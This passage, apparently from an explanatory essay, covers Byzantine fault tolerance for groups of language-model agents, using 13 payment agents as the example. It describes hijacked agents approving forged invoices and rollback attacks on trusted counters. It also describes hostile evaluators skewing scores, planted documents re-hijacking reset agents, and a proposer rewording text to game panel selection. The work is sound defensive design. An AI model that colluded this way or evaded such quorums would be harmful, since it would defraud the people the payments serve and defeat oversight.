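A trusted counter can meet the first requirement. It is a small piece of protected hardware or software in each agent's computer that numbers every outgoing message and never uses the same number twice. Suppose a compromised agent sends one firm "approve invoice A" as message 57 and another firm "approve invoice B" as message 58. The second firm notices that message 57 is missing and doesn't accept message 58 until it has seen message 57. *Efficient Byzantine Fault Tolerance using Trusted Execution Environment* (2021) describes this rule. The counter can also save time by reducing the message stages from three to two, as it does in a protocol called MinBFT, according to *Scalable Byzantine Consensus via Hardware-assisted Secret Sharing* (2016).

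A shared log has a similar effect if every agent sees the same entries and nobody can change them. The group then depends on the log, whether one operator runs it or the agents maintain it through their own protocol.

The higher limit comes with a weaker guarantee. Ben-David and Nayak (2021), in *Classifying Trusted Hardware via Unidirectional Communication*, explain that it applies when the decision may come from any member, including a compromised one. If the group must always reach a decision, and must choose whatever its honest members unanimously prefer, n must still be greater than 3f unless message delays are known.

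Suppose the 13 agents try to tolerate five compromised ones. Five vote to pay, four vote to refuse, and four are silent. The group can't wait for the silent agents, since they may have crashed. If the five payers are compromised and the silent agents want to refuse, the group must refuse. If the four refusers are compromised and the silent agents want to pay, it must pay. The group receives the same votes in both cases, and no agent has sent conflicting votes, so a trusted counter can't help.

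This may be acceptable for payments if doing nothing is a safe default. With six compromised agents and a quorum of seven, every payment needs at least one honest approval, and any payment that all seven honest agents approve goes through. The only loss is that the group may not reach a decision when its honest agents disagree.

A lower quorum also leaves less room for honest mistakes. Suppose each honest agent approves 10% of forged invoices, independently of the others. With six compromised agents and a quorum of seven, the attackers need one mistaken approval from the seven honest agents, and they get it for about 52% of forgeries. With four compromised agents and a quorum of nine, they need five from the nine honest agents, which happens for fewer than one forgery in a thousand.

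The counter can also fail. *Vivisecting the Dissection* (2023) discusses rollback attacks, in which whoever controls the computer restores an old state of the trusted component so that it reuses a number. Defenses add delay, but this matters less when the agents are far apart and messages are already slow. Without a defense, a group with a quorum of seven would be worse off than under the classical protocol, because a single compromised agent could get both invoices paid. Even a perfect counter can't detect whether someone hijacked the model before it voted.

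### Choose the best answer instead of the leader's

Many tasks call for an open-ended answer rather than a yes or no, and early designs for language model agents had a leader propose one. In BlockAgents, a 2024 system, some agents write answers and others evaluate them. The first evaluator to publish a valid record of its assessments becomes the leader, and the others debate and vote on the leader's proposal. If the proposal doesn't win a majority within a set number of rounds, the process starts again with a new leader.

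Jo and Park (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, identify two weaknesses in leader-based designs. Several bad leaders in a row can cause long delays, and the group may accept a mediocre proposal even when a better answer exists. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* also criticizes leaders as open to manipulation, and instead has each receiving agent score the answers.

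Jo and Park's alternative, DecentLLMs, has no leader:

1. **Answer.** The user sends a question to a group of workers. Each worker answers alone and sends its answer to all the evaluators through a broadcast protocol, so a worker can't give different evaluators different answers.
2. **Score.** Each evaluator scores every answer from 0 to 20 on five criteria, such as whether it contradicts known facts or contains faulty logic.
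3. **Combine.** The evaluators broadcast their scores to one another. Each evaluator's five scores for an answer form a point in five dimensions, and the combined score is the geometric median of these points, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them.
4. **Select.** The answer with the highest combined score wins. Every honest evaluator calculates the same result and sends it to the user.

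When evaluators score a single criterion, the geometric median is the ordinary median, which stays within the range of honest scores as long as most evaluators are honest.

The method combines scores because the answers are hard to filter. Xu and colleagues converted agents' written reasons into vectors that should be close together when the texts have similar meanings. The honest agents' reasons were often farther from one another than the attackers' reasons were from the center of the honest group, so any filter loose enough to keep the honest reasons would let most attacks through. A stricter output format made the honest reasons about twenty times more similar, which made filtering possible.

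Honest judges can distort scores as badly as hostile ones. *RoPoLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) tested 13 models as judges. The smallest produced output that the software couldn't read, and therefore scored as zero, in up to 33% of cases on one set of prompts. Combining scores with the geometric median limits such damage as long as fewer than half of the judges fail. But failures tended to coincide, with correlations of 0.45 to 0.53, so a majority of judges may fail together more often than their individual failure rates suggest. When judges were imprecise but didn't fail outright, a plain average worked better than the geometric median.

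DecentLLMs requires an honest majority among the workers and another among the evaluators. If the 13 payment agents were split into six workers and seven evaluators, four compromised evaluators (31% of all 13) could control the scores. If the attacker can choose which agents to compromise, the system is certain to tolerate only two (15%), because three compromised workers would end the honest majority among the six. It could tolerate five (38%) if two happened to be workers and three evaluators.

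Jo and Park tested accuracy on 100 difficult exam questions. DecentLLMs got 71 right, compared with 64 for a leader that needs two thirds of the votes and 50 for one that needs a majority. But they calculated the leaders' results without running a leader-based system. They assumed that agents vote for any proposal better than their own answer, and that the leader always proposes the worst answer that could still win, though real leaders would sometimes propose better ones. With nine workers, the worst winning answer is the fourth-best under the two-thirds rule and the fifth-best under the majority rule.

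The evaluators were also much stronger models than the workers. They included Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the largest worker had 27 billion parameters. Jo and Park did not check how many questions one evaluator would have got right alone.

In simulations, the evaluators took about 221 seconds to reach a decision, regardless of how many were compromised. The leader-based designs took steadily longer with each additional bad leader in a row.

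Jo and Park tested the fault limit on a single question by adding hostile evaluators to eight honest ones. The group chose a correct answer with up to six hostile evaluators (43% of 14). With seven (47% of 15), it chose the hostile worker's answer, even though most evaluators were still honest. The geometric median limits how far attackers can move a score, but it doesn't guarantee that the best answer keeps the highest score.

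The ordinary median, a simpler rule, would have done better here than the geometric median. The published table gives each honest evaluator's total score for every answer, out of 100. With seven hostile evaluators, the median total would have been 66 for the best right answers and 39 for the hostile one. The geometric median probably failed because the hostile evaluators all gave identical scores, while the honest ones disagreed on several criteria at once.

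The hostile answer was also easy to recognize, because hostile workers inserted advertisements and changed numbers at random. Even so, the evaluators ranked one honest worker's wrong answer above two right ones. Jo and Park conclude that the scoring needs to be more reliable.

### Draw a random committee

Involving every agent in every decision takes a lot of communication in a large population. If all agents message one another, 10,000 agents exchange about 100 million messages per stage, while a committee of 100 exchanges about 10,000. If the system draws the committee at random, the committee's share of compromised agents should be close to the population's.

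The larger a randomly chosen committee is, the closer the compromised share of the population can safely get to one third. Suppose 20% of a very large population is compromised. A committee of ten can tolerate three compromised members, and the chance that it contains four or more is about 12%. A committee of 100 can tolerate 33, and the chance that it contains 34 or more is only about 0.07%.

Even a small risk per draw adds up: if a new committee of 100 were drawn every hour, one would exceed its limit about every eight weeks on average. The compromised share of the population also has to be well below the limit, because at 30%, a committee of 100 exceeds its limit about 22% of the time. Combining committees with protection against equivocation greatly reduces the risk. At 20% compromised, it falls to about 3% for a committee of ten and to less than one in a billion for a committee of 100.

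These figures assume that attackers can't influence the draw or hijack the chosen members after learning who they are. In He and Yu's *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026), a fixed procedure chooses the agents that will review a proposal, and a final checkpoint repeats the selection so that nobody can substitute a more favorable panel. But the procedure breaks ties using a code calculated from the proposal's text, so a compromised proposer might reword its proposal until the ties are broken in its favor.

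A committee is a poor choice for the 13 payment agents. If four of them are compromised, the full group still works. A random committee of four tolerates only one compromised member, and in this case it would have two or more 35% of the time.

### Reset agents on a schedule

If an attacker hijacks one payment agent a week and nobody notices, the group exceeds its limit of four in the fifth week. Resetting agents before the attacker controls more than four prevents this. The system in Castro and Liskov's *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance and Proactive Recovery* (2002) restores every replica periodically, even if nothing seems wrong with it. It survives any number of faults over its lifetime, provided fewer than a third of the replicas become faulty within one window of vulnerability, which can be as short as a few minutes.

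With daily resets, an attacker that hijacks one payment agent a week would never control more than one at a time. To exceed the limit, it would have to hijack five within one window. An attacker might instead try to lengthen the window by flooding the network to delay the resets, but Castro and Liskov's system can detect this.

The replicated file server ran between 2% faster and 24% slower than ordinary versions. An agent that goes offline during its reset uses up one of the four places, so a group should not reset many agents at once. Each agent also needs new signing keys, or an attacker that copied the old ones could keep voting in the agent's name.

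Language model agents are harder to reset effectively. A clean copy that reads the same planted document may be hijacked again within minutes. An agent that rebuilds its memory from a log may reload the attacker's text. Resets also do little against a convention that the other agents pass on to the reset agent, or a shared flaw that lets an attacker hijack every agent at once.

### Vary the models and the operators

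Using different models makes a group less likely to exceed its protocol's limit on compromised agents, though it doesn't change the limit. One flaw may compromise every agent that runs the same model, so the number of agents running any one model should not exceed the limit. A group of 13 agents with a limit of four therefore needs at least four models. If the group prevents equivocation and can tolerate six compromised agents, three models are enough. The same reasoning applies to administrators who run several agents and to makers of trusted counters.

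He and Yu measured the benefit of variety among agents on 500 invented changes to computer systems, such as deleting old backups. In their main test, two, four or seven agents reviewed each change, depending on its risk. The varied panels combined different models with different roles, such as security auditor and database administrator.

| Who reviews the change | Unsafe changes approved | Safe changes rejected |
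|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 34.7% | 2.1% |
| The proposing agent itself | 18.5% | 8.7% |
| A panel running one model | 21.0% | 6.8% |
| A varied panel | 0.3% | 3.1% |

A panel of identical models did no better at stopping unsafe changes than a single agent that checked its own work. But the single-model panels all used a small, fast model, while the varied panels could also use two of the strongest models available, so some of the varied panels' improvement probably comes from better models. He and Yu work for the company whose product the design extends, and they wrote the test cases.

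They also simulated reviewers whose failures coincide. Varied panels approved 0.1% of unsafe changes when failures were independent and 8.4% when they were perfectly correlated. These tests measured mistakes, not hijacking. Review by a varied panel typically took 1.5 to 4.1 seconds, and a panel of seven used about 83,000 tokens per change.

### What thirteen payment agents can tolerate

The table applies each design to the 13 agents. The other rows build on the first, except DecentLLMs, which is better suited to choosing among written payment plans than to approving a single invoice. The percentages are shares of all 13 agents.

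| Design | Attack it addresses | What the 13 agents tolerate | Cost | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents propose, code counts the votes | Confusing the models about the protocol | 4 (31%), with a quorum of 9 | One model call per vote, plus the protocol's messages | Proof for the vote, experiments for the quality of approvals |
| The same, with trusted counters | Approving two conflicting payments | 6 (46%), with a quorum of 7, but possibly no decision if honest agents disagree | Trusted hardware in every agent's computer | Proof, if the counters can't be rolled back |
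| DecentLLMs with 6 workers and 7 evaluators | Bad leaders and biased scores | Any 2 (15%), or up to 5 (38%) in favorable positions | 13 model calls, and about 221 seconds in Jo and Park's test | Proof that scores stay bounded, small experiment on the choice of answer |
| Random committee of 4 | None in a group this small | Less than the full group: 4 compromised agents exceed the committee's limit in 35% of draws | Fewer messages and model calls | Proof, if the draw is random |
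| Scheduled resets | Hijacking agents one by one | 4 per window, any number in total | Up to 24% slower for Castro and Liskov's file server | Proof and experiment for ordinary software, neither for hijacked language models |
| At least 4 models, none on more than 4 agents | One flaw that hijacks every copy of a model | Still 4, but now including every agent that runs one model | Maintaining several models | Experiments on mistakes, neither proof nor experiment for hijacking |
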